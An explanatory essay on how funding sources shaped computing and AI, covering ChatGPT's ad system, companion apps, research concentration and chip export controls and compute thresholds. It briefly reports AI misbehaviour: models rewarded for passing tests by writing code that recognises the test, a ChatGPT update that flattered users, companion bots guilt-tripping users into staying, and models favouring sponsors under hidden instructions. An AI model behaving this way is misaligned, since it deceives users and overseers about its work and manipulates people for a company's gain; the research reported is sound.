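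*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared companies that narrowly won an award with ones that narrowly lost in the same competition. These companies should be similar in other ways, so later differences probably come from the award. Winners of open awards later got more venture capital, more patents and more defense contracts outside the program than the losers. Winners of traditional awards did no better on new technology than the losers, but they became more dependent on the program. A Cato Institute brief notes a long-standing complaint that the program supports companies that live off repeated awards.

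This fits the contrast between ARPA's loosely directed grants and the Pentagon's Ada mandate. But the Air Force awards were small, and the comparison covers only companies near the cutoff. It doesn't show that SAGE would have produced better computers if the Air Force had let its contractors decide what to build.

All three studies measure how much research took place, where, in which fields or how productive it was, but none measures design choices. Moretti and colleagues' estimate would be the same whether or not the internet's engineers had included billing, and a patent count can't show whether a browser accepts third-party cookies. Gross and Sampat come closest, because they show that a payer changed which fields inventors worked in, but two radar sets with very different designs would count as work in the same field.

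### Which historical claims hold up

Statistical studies and the early purchases of integrated circuits both give good evidence that defense money made American electronics grow faster. The stronger claim that modern electronics exists because of defense money is not well supported, because telephone customers paid for the development of its most important component, the transistor, and civilian companies were looking for uses for it within a few years.

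Minitel strengthens the case that the internet's first funders shaped its defaults. The French authority had to collect money from callers, and it built a network that could bill them. ARPA and the universities didn't have to charge users, and TCP/IP left billing out. Both networks used packet switching, so who paid again seems to have had little effect on that choice.

Sexual services attracted early customers to the network in France, even though the government disliked these services, much as pornography attracted early buyers to video recorders in the United States. Their early role therefore seems to depend more on privacy and easy payment than on who funds the technology. But there is no sign that they determined the network's design. Newspapers and banks used the same network, and every Kiosque service gave its callers the same anonymity.

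A mass online service does not necessarily need advertising, since Minitel had 25,000 services in 1997 and little advertising on the network. But Americans would have found the French solution hard to copy, because it needed a company that already billed nearly every home and was free to sell other services through that bill. AT&T was the only American company that came close, and the 1956 decree had confined it to telecommunications.

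## Who pays for AI in 2026 and what they ask for

Military money also paid for early AI. In 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which had funded Whirlwind, supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, one of the first neural networks. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers until its answers improve. ARPA then became the main funder of AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, where most researchers preferred to write a program's rules by hand. ARPA reduced this funding in the 1970s, after Congress told the Pentagon to stick to research with a clear military use.

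Video game players paid for the hardware that made large neural networks practical. A graphics chip has to work out the color of millions of pixels many times a second, so it has hundreds of small processors that run at the same time. Training a neural network takes the same kind of arithmetic. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a network on two Nvidia gaming cards and won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Nvidia still earned more than half of its revenue from gaming in its 2016 financial year.

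Gamers influenced which company supplied AI chips, but their needs probably didn't determine how the chips work. Google designed its own chips for neural networks and began using them in 2015, and like Nvidia's, they were built to do huge numbers of multiplications at once. Gamers' spending let Nvidia develop CUDA, software that lets programmers use its chips for work other than graphics. Researchers have since written so much code for CUDA that switching to another maker is expensive.

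Advertising revenue paid for the next stage of AI research. Google bought the Toronto group's company in 2013 and the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and Facebook opened its own AI laboratory. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, a neural network design that they tested on translation. The design is not specific to advertising, and nearly all chatbots now use a version of it. Bell Labs had likewise developed the transistor with steady income from another business.

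OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit, but training larger models soon cost more than donors would give. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion, then about $12 billion more. Amazon and Google invested billions in Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. All three investors rent out computers through their cloud services, and they sold the two AI companies much of the compute (computing power) they used to train and run models. Some of the investment therefore came back as sales.

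### The money in 2026

Fortune's October 2026 article *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* gives the big technology companies' planned capital spending, much of it for data centers and chips. The figure for Anthropic's revenue is from its securities filing of November 2. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* gives OpenAI's revenue for the same quarter, and Fortune reported OpenAI's annualized revenue in December. Annualized figures scale up a recent short period to a full year. The advertising figure is from OpenAI's finance chief, quoted in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). The last row is the combined maximum value of four contracts that the Pentagon awarded in mid-2025 to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

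| | Amount ($ billion) | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's capital spending | about 220 | 2026 |
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Google's owner | up to 205 | 2026 |
| Microsoft's capital spending | about 170 | 2026 |
| Meta's capital spending | up to 145 | 2026 |
| Anthropic's revenue | 17 | July–September 2026 |
| OpenAI's revenue | 10 | July–September 2026 |
| OpenAI's revenue, annualized | about 50 | end of November 2026 |
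| ChatGPT advertising, annualized | 3 | after Cyber Monday, November 30, 2026 |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies | up to 0.8 | full length of the contracts |

The four technology companies plan to spend up to $740 billion, over 900 times the value of the Pentagon's four contracts. The Pentagon also buys AI from weapons makers and software companies, so its total spending is higher, but its share is still far below the three-quarters of computing that government paid for before 1960. The Pentagon has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use of Claude.

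Revenue from customers covered 48% of OpenAI's operating costs in the third quarter and 97% of Anthropic's. OpenAI spent about $20.9 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which investors paid for. Anthropic's operating loss was $567 million, but it has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, so the company depends on continued growth or on more money from investors and lenders.

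Advertising brings in revenue at a yearly rate of $3 billion, about 6% of OpenAI's total of roughly $50 billion. EconoTimes cautions that this may be a seasonal peak. Before the holiday shopping period the rate was $2 billion, which would be 4% of the total. Even so, the advertising business has grown fast since it began in February.

Advertising pays for much more AI indirectly. Fortune (2026) puts Google's advertising business at $265 billion a year. Ads bring in about three-quarters of Alphabet's revenue and almost all of Meta's. If their capital spending is divided in the same proportions, advertisers fund about $295 billion of it, which is 40% of the four companies' total and roughly a hundred times ChatGPT's advertising revenue. This estimate is rough because both companies are spending more cash than they bring in, so they also have to borrow or use savings, and because some of the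 new data centers will serve cloud customers or the existing ad systems. Lenders, though, are relying largely on the advertising profits.

### How ChatGPT chooses an ad

OpenAI shows ads to adults who use ChatGPT's free version or its cheapest subscription, Go. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page for advertisers, people on the more expensive plans don't see ads, and neither do users the company identifies as under 18.

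EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system works. Suppose someone asks for help planning a camping trip with two small children.

1. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It looks for ads with similar embeddings, such as ones for tents.
2. A language model reads the conversation and nominates some of these ads.
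3. Filters remove ads that break OpenAI's rules, come from advertisers who have used up their budget, or duplicate another ad.
4. An auction picks the winner and sets the price.
5. A last check drops the ad if it seems inappropriate or arrives too late. Otherwise ChatGPT shows it below the answer, with a short introduction by a separate model.

OpenAI's ad auction weights each bid by the ad's relevance, much like the auction Google adopted in 2002. For ads priced by the click, OpenAI suggests a starting bid of $3 to $5. Advertisers can describe the kinds of conversation they want their ads to appear near, but they can't buy exact keywords.

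If a user leaves personalization on, the system can also draw on other parts of their ChatGPT history. People tell ChatGPT about their plans and budgets directly, so OpenAI doesn't need third-party cookies for this, and a browser that blocks tracking across websites doesn't limit it. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that advertisers can now bid through two companies from the older web-advertising industry, whose software also places ads on ordinary websites.

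### Do the ads affect the answers?

OpenAI promises in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that advertising doesn't influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers can't see private conversations. The ad system has its own models and code, so information should pass from the conversation to the ads but not back.

Outside researchers have confirmed that ChatGPT's ads are visibly separate from its answers. Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts, held more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts that represented poorer neighborhoods were more likely to get ads. The odds fell by about 2% for each extra $1,000 of median household income, or about 18% for an extra $10,000. The researchers couldn't say why, but the cause might be the advertisers' choices or the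 simulated conversations.

An audit of this kind can't detect a subtle change in the answers. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

influence = chance of recommending a product with the commercial intervention − chance without it

If a chatbot would normally recommend a tent to 20% of people who ask, but recommends it to 26% after the chatbot's developer makes a deal with the tent's manufacturer, the deal's influence is 6 percentage points. Users see only one of the two versions, so they can't make this comparison. OpenAI could, but an outsider would need a copy of the model that no commercial goal had affected. The influence is even harder to measure when it changes how an answer describes the options rather than which product it names.

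OpenAI says its measures of consumer trust haven't fallen since the ads began. That is reassuring about the ads people notice, but people can keep trusting a biased answer if they don't notice the bias. Qiu and Mei cite experiments in which users often missed ads that researchers had woven into a chatbot's replies.

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 23 models would favor a sponsor when a company asked them to. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant, with hidden instructions that suggested but did not require giving certain airlines priority. It then had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of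 users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiment on twelve models and found that they recommended the sponsored flight far less often when the user added a short request for a table. Few travelers would think of doing this unless they already suspected the assistant.

In the flight experiments, a sentence or two of hidden instructions was enough to sway most models, so the separation depends on OpenAI continuing to choose to maintain it. The researchers wrote those instructions themselves, so the experiments aren't evidence that ChatGPT favors its advertisers.

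OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August, according to Southern (2026) in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, which are chatbots that advertisers pay for and people can reach by clicking an ad, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. This keeps advertisers out of ChatGPT's own answers, but ads now look more like answers than they did in February. Google's search ads similarly came to look more like search results when they lost their colored background in 2013.

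### The incentive to prolong use

*Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay on the website of the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, argues that advertisers are a second customer "with the real money", and that developers will start to shape their users to suit advertisers. The revenue figures don't support this yet, because OpenAI still gains far more by persuading someone to subscribe than by showing them ads. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so $3 billion a year from ads is about $3 for each of them. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $240 a year, or 80 times as much.

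The incentive to keep people talking is also weaker than on a social network. OpenAI has to pay for the compute behind each reply, and a two-hour conversation about a divorce gives it little to sell. It earns more when people return often with questions about things to buy. But long personal conversations reveal details that can help it choose later ads, and the incentive to prolong them could grow as replies get cheaper.

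Chatbot makers had reasons to please their users before there were any ads. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT within days because it flattered people and praised bad ideas. The company explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. Any company that depends on people coming back, as Minitel's chat services did, has some temptation to keep them hooked, and advertising adds to it. There is little public evidence so far on whether ads have made ChatGPT's conversations longer.

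### Adult mode and companion chatbots

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow sexually explicit conversations for adults. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it indefinitely in March.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes several problems with the product. Engineers had trained the models to avoid sexual content, and when they trained them on explicit material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. The system for guessing users' ages was wrong about 10% of the time. If it erred equally often for all ages, it would let in one in ten children who tried. OpenAI already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to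 deaths, and advisers feared that users would become emotionally dependent. Investors doubted that a product with "relatively small upside" was worth the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

OpenAI had hundreds of millions of users and was trying to sell to businesses, so it could gain little from explicit chat and risked a much larger income by offering it. PayPal had made a similar calculation about gambling in 2002. The first sellers of videotapes were in the opposite position because they badly needed customers.

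Smaller companies sell companionship, with or without sex. The analytics company Appfigures estimated in August 2025 that companion apps would take in about $120 million that year, or about 1% of OpenAI's revenue at the time. The estimate leaves out payments on websites and spending by people who use a general chatbot as a companion. Even if the true figure were five times as high, this market would be a far smaller share of AI than explicit tapes were of recorded video in the late 1970s. Larger AI companies have generally been cautious, and the main exception is xAI, which added a flirtatious animated companion to its chatbot Grok in July 2025.

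Companion apps give the clearest evidence of design aimed at prolonging use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. In roughly four out of ten, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye, often out of curiosity or annoyance. One of the six apps, a wellness service, used none of these tactics, so companion apps can be built without them.

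Character.AI, the best-known companion company, let people chat with invented characters and was once valued at over $1 billion. In 2024 Google hired its founders and paid a reported $2.7 billion, mostly to license its technology and buy out its investors. Families sued the company over the deaths of children who had used it, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. It announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, published in December, the company said the service would keep running under a new owner and the sale wouldn't include minors' data. The winning bid was just over $32 million, about 3% of the earlier valuation. The sale still needs a court's approval.

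Civitai lost the ability to take card payments over explicit images, but Character.AI's main problems were lawsuits and the loss of its youngest users. Character.AI's collapse suggests that a company selling companionship to teenagers can face legal costs larger than the income it earns from them. It doesn't show that nobody will pay for companionship.

### What business customers reward

Businesses provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the company. They usually pay either for each token (a fragment of a word) that a model reads or writes, or for each employee who uses the product. They want models that finish tasks correctly, follow instructions, keep company data confidential and don't cost too much. A bank that uses AI to answer customers doesn't want them to stay online longer than they need to.

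Programming became the largest business use early on, partly because software is easy to check. A company can run the code to see whether it works, and an AI developer can use the same kind of test to train its next model. This training rewards whatever the test measures, so models sometimes learn to pass without solving the problem, for instance by writing code that recognizes the test and returns the expected result. Customers will complain about code that fails, but they may not notice code that works but will be hard to maintain.

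Charging by the token also gives a developer some reason to prefer long answers, just as charging by the minute gave Minitel's services a reason to prefer long calls. But business buyers can compare what different suppliers charge for a finished task, which most Minitel callers could not easily do.

The two companies' policies on ads match their sources of income. Qiu and Mei write that Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads and paid product placements. Anthropic gives up little revenue by doing so because businesses pay most of its bills, much as Apple could afford to block third-party cookies. OpenAI has far more users who pay nothing, but according to The Next Web, investors were still more interested in a "super app" for businesses that would combine ChatGPT with coding assistants than in explicit chat.

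### Does the companies' money narrow AI research?

*Irresponsible AI* (Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues, 2025) argues that large technology companies have steered research toward ever larger, general-purpose models because those companies own the data and compute that such models require. The paper cites several signs of their influence. The share of papers at two leading AI conferences with an author from a big technology company rose from 13% in 2008–09 to 47% in 2018–19. The share of new PhDs in AI-related fields at American and Canadian universities who went to industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020. In 2025, seven of the twelve board members of NeurIPS, one of the two conferences, worked for companies.

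These figures show that companies are widely involved in AI research, but not that the research has become narrower. Joel Klinger and colleagues tested this more directly in *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) by measuring the range of topics in AI papers. They found that the range had stopped growing, and that companies' research was less varied than universities' but more influential. Companies concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and compute, and did less work on health or on AI's effects on society.

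Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described how this can happen without anyone planning it in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). She argued that a research idea often wins because it suits the available chips. Transformers run well on Nvidia's hardware, so they attract researchers, whose results give chip makers a reason to design for transformers. This resembles Arthur's model of lock-in. An idea that needs a different kind of chip may perform poorly in tests even if it would have done better with equal investment.

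One reply is that so many researchers turned to large neural networks because the networks worked. Governments had funded AI programs with hand-written rules for decades without getting anything like a modern chatbot, and a government agency choosing among projects in 2020 might well have backed larger models too.

Defenders of the companies also point to competition. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with Google, Meta and several Chinese companies, and a customer who dislikes one model can try another. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best at reasoning and cost much less to use, and rivals soon cut prices. But in a 2025 survey of 150 technical decision-makers by Menlo Ventures, which invests in Anthropic, only 11% had changed suppliers in the past year, while 66% had stayed with theirs and moved to a newer model.

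Competition pushes companies to fix a model that is slow, expensive or unreliable. It gives them much less reason to fund research that no customer would pay for, such as a study of how chatbots affect teenagers or a method that might be useful in 20 years. Liebowitz and Margolis rely on owners to promote better designs, but a basic research idea often has no such owner. Competing companies can also all bet on the same technology. DeepSeek trained its model on Nvidia chips and used a transformer, like the companies it was undercutting.

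## Oversight through chips, data centers and computing thresholds

OpenAI and DeepSeek compete for customers, but both have trained models on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese company TSMC made. Google designs its own AI chips, and TSMC makes those too. There are far fewer chip suppliers than AI companies, so a regulator who wants to know who is building powerful AI has fewer companies to watch if it watches the suppliers.

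The supply of chips is one possible intervention point, a place in the making, funding or selling of AI where a regulator can observe or stop something. Earlier technologies suggest four questions to ask about any such place:

- *How few firms control it?* Pornhub changed its rules within days because two card networks handled most of its customers' cards.
- *How visible is the activity there?* Banks could block bets automatically because every payment request carried a merchant code.
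- *How costly is it to go around?* Federal agencies got around the OSI mandate by buying the software and never switching it on, which took almost no effort.
- *Does it act before or after a design is fixed?* Europe's consent rules came more than a decade after browsers had begun accepting third-party cookies.

### From lithography machines to cloud providers

Chip factories use lithography machines to project circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, which cost roughly $200 million or more each.

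| | Firms in control | Visibility | Cost of going around | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Very high | Many years of research | Years before training |
| Making advanced chips | Mostly TSMC | High, in a few factories | Tens of billions of dollars | Months or years before training |
| Selling AI chips | Mostly Nvidia | High at first sale, low at resale | Moderate, through smuggling | Before training |
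| Renting out chips | A few large cloud providers and many small ones | Provider sees the customer and the chips in use | Low where another provider will take the customer | During training |

Controls at the top of this table are the strongest but the least precise. Blocking the sale of a lithography machine affects hospitals as well as weapons laboratories, and the effect takes years to appear. A cloud provider can cut off a single customer in an afternoon, but that customer may find another provider.

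China has made fairly advanced chips without EUV machines, the best chipmaking machines, which the Netherlands has never let ASML ship there. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making phone chips for Huawei with older machines by exposing each layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. The same year, the United States restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and extended the license requirement to 21 other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, but it hadn't yet made a working chip.

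*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the main case for using chips to oversee AI. It argues that compute is unusual among the things AI needs because sellers can withhold chips, while anyone can copy data, algorithms or trained models. Large clusters of chips are also easy to detect because they fill buildings and draw a lot of power. Regulators can measure compute, and a handful of companies dominate several steps of chip production. Governments could therefore use compute to see who is training advanced AI and to influence which systems get built.

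Since 2024 the US government has done much more to control who gets chips than to find out what American companies do with them. President Biden's 2023 executive order told companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Chip rules can limit who trains an AI model and how large the model is. Even if perfectly enforced, they have little effect on how the model behaves, such as whether a chatbot flatters its users or favors an advertiser.

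### US export rules as of December 2026

In 1962 the US government could influence chip design because it bought every integrated circuit. Its purchases are now a small part of the market, so it relies on export licenses granted by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

The controls on AI chips began in October 2022 and have changed direction several times. In 2023 BIS required a license for sales to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country. In January 2025 it published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but four months later it announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule. This left some doubt about whether sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still required a license. Quartz (2026) reported on whether these subsidiaries had bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licenses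 in countries like Malaysia. On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified that the 2023 requirement had remained in force, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Sales to China itself had meanwhile become easier. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. The conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and checks on customers and remote users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

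Chinese companies could also rent chips in data centers abroad without owning or importing any. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to stop this, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. BIS then issued a rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026. Unusually, other departments had written it. BIS (2026) credited the Treasury and the National Security Council, and *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen this happen.

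According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers chips already in a data center if it later starts using them this way. Existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license. Separately, sellers now need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

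"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance. A chip's processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 units. The limit is therefore about 760 H100s.

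All affected customers of a data center, or of several data centers that operate as a single system, count toward the same limit. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider whether to keep the computers that serve Chinese customers separate. Small separate sites are poorly suited to training a large model, but they can run a finished one for customers reasonably well.

### Smuggling and the effect on Chinese laboratories

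The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Criminal cases cover far fewer. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, some labeled with an invented brand name. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. The true total is uncertain, but chips that fit in a suitcase are much harder to control than lithography machines.

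Remote access was easier to stop because it depends on companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. Companies have delayed or canceled $12.58 billion in cloud business since the November rule, according to a SemiAnalysis count reported by AIAIAI.FYI. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train more of their models in China and run them abroad.

The controls haven't kept Chinese companies from building strong models, though they seem to have made it harder. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Introl cites data suggesting that the gap in compute between the United States and China has widened under the controls, though that doesn't necessarily mean the gap between their models has widened too.

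Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, objects that the controls create a protected market for Chinese chips. Programmers who can't get Nvidia's chips have to write for Huawei's, which weakens Nvidia's CUDA lock-in. This is a serious long-term drawback, and it grows with each year of restrictions. It will take effect sooner if Chinese chipmakers are short of customers than if they are short of manufacturing capacity. While they lack EUV machines, they are mostly short of capacity, and more customers can't do much about that.

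### The thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations

Most laws on advanced AI define which models they cover by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Biden's executive order used 10^26, as does SB 53, the frontier AI law California passed in 2025. The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois all impose duties such as incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

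A developer can estimate the number before training begins:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens of text, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That total was above the European threshold but below the Californian one.

In practice, an H100 performs perhaps 400 trillion operations a second in training, so 10^26 operations would take 25,000 of them nearly four months. A cluster of that size draws about as much electricity as a small town, so its owner can't easily hide it. But outsiders can't tell from the electricity use whether the chips are training one large model, training several small ones or answering customers' questions, so regulators depend on the developer's count of operations, or on a cloud provider's records if the developer rents its chips.

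### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that the compute required falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years.

| Years later | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed for a four-month run |
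|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 25,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 4,200 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 690 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 120 |

The required compute falls below Europe's threshold after about 15 months. After two years the run needs 690 H100s, which is below November's limit of about 760, so a foreign data center could rent them to a Chinese laboratory without needing a license under that rule.

The estimate is sensitive to how fast efficiency improves. At only threefold a year, matching the same model after two years would still take 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the European threshold. Small developers may also gain less than the average, because some improvements help much more in large training runs than in small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*).

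Erosion matters less if a law only aims to cover the best models of the day, since their developers have generally used more compute each year. But in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed that the figure included the later stages of training. A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded the threshold.

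When Anthropic supported California's bill, it called a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. At a sixfold annual rate, lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only 15 months of progress.

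International agreements based on inspecting large data centers have the same problem. backslashN describes a proposal that would let researchers publish better algorithms freely, assuming that inspectors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. That assumption gets weaker as the necessary clusters shrink. Export controls also delay rivals less than the difference in chips suggests. With sixfold yearly progress in algorithms, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute could reach the same capability about 15 months later.

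### Limits based on text prediction

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed measuring how well a model predicts text instead of how much compute went into it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that the ability to predict text underlies most of what AI systems can do.

During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity measures how good these predictions are, and lower scores are better. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

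Pachocki expects new "transformative capabilities" at scores between about 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's test. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. A week later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, backed such limits, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

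This yardstick avoids the erosion problem because a more efficient training method lowers the score directly. That matters because OpenAI's scores have recently been falling faster. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the scores of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

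Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but objected that the score leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same pretraining score but got 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The gap was larger between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had similar pretraining scores but got 127 and 149 on the capability index, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

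*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have barely constrained the models of the next three years. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

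Developers' scores are also hard to compare, because their models split text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, with −ln(p) values that add up to 910. A model that splits the text into 1,300 tokens averages 0.70, while one that splits it into 1,600 averages 0.57, although it predicts no better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Claude uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's models, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but developers would still have to agree on a secret test text that none of them had trained on.

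According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would instead measure what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new models AI does itself. Outside evaluators would have access to the laboratories' internal processes. These measurements are closer to the dangers that worry both companies. But a developer can calculate its compute before training and check its prediction score during pretraining, while it can test the finished model only after spending most of the money. Pachocki's proposal allows for "other measurements", so the companies may disagree less about what to measure than about which number should trigger a halt.

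### Costs to competition, privacy and open research

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected in October 2026 to a draft bill from Anthropic that set its threshold at 10^25 operations. He warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million and one of 10^26 about $140 million. Many start-ups can raise $14 million, so Sacks has a point about how many companies the threshold could cover. The burden on them would depend on what the law requires. California, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

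Export rules also favor some companies over others. Many American-owned buyers can send chips to the five newly restricted countries without the license that local competitors need. Smaller cloud providers may turn away lawful Asian customers rather than investigate who owns them, much as American banks declined payments for legal bets in New Jersey.

Oversight of rented chips requires providers to know who their customers are and who owns them. Providers can count the chips a customer uses without reading any data, so a rule based on quantity needn't expose anyone's research or medical records. Checking what the chips are doing is more intrusive. Some members of Congress want exported chips to report their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shutdown features in its chips. Nvidia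 denied having built any, but a mandatory tracking feature would give foreign buyers good reason for distrust, as the Clipper chip did in the 1990s.

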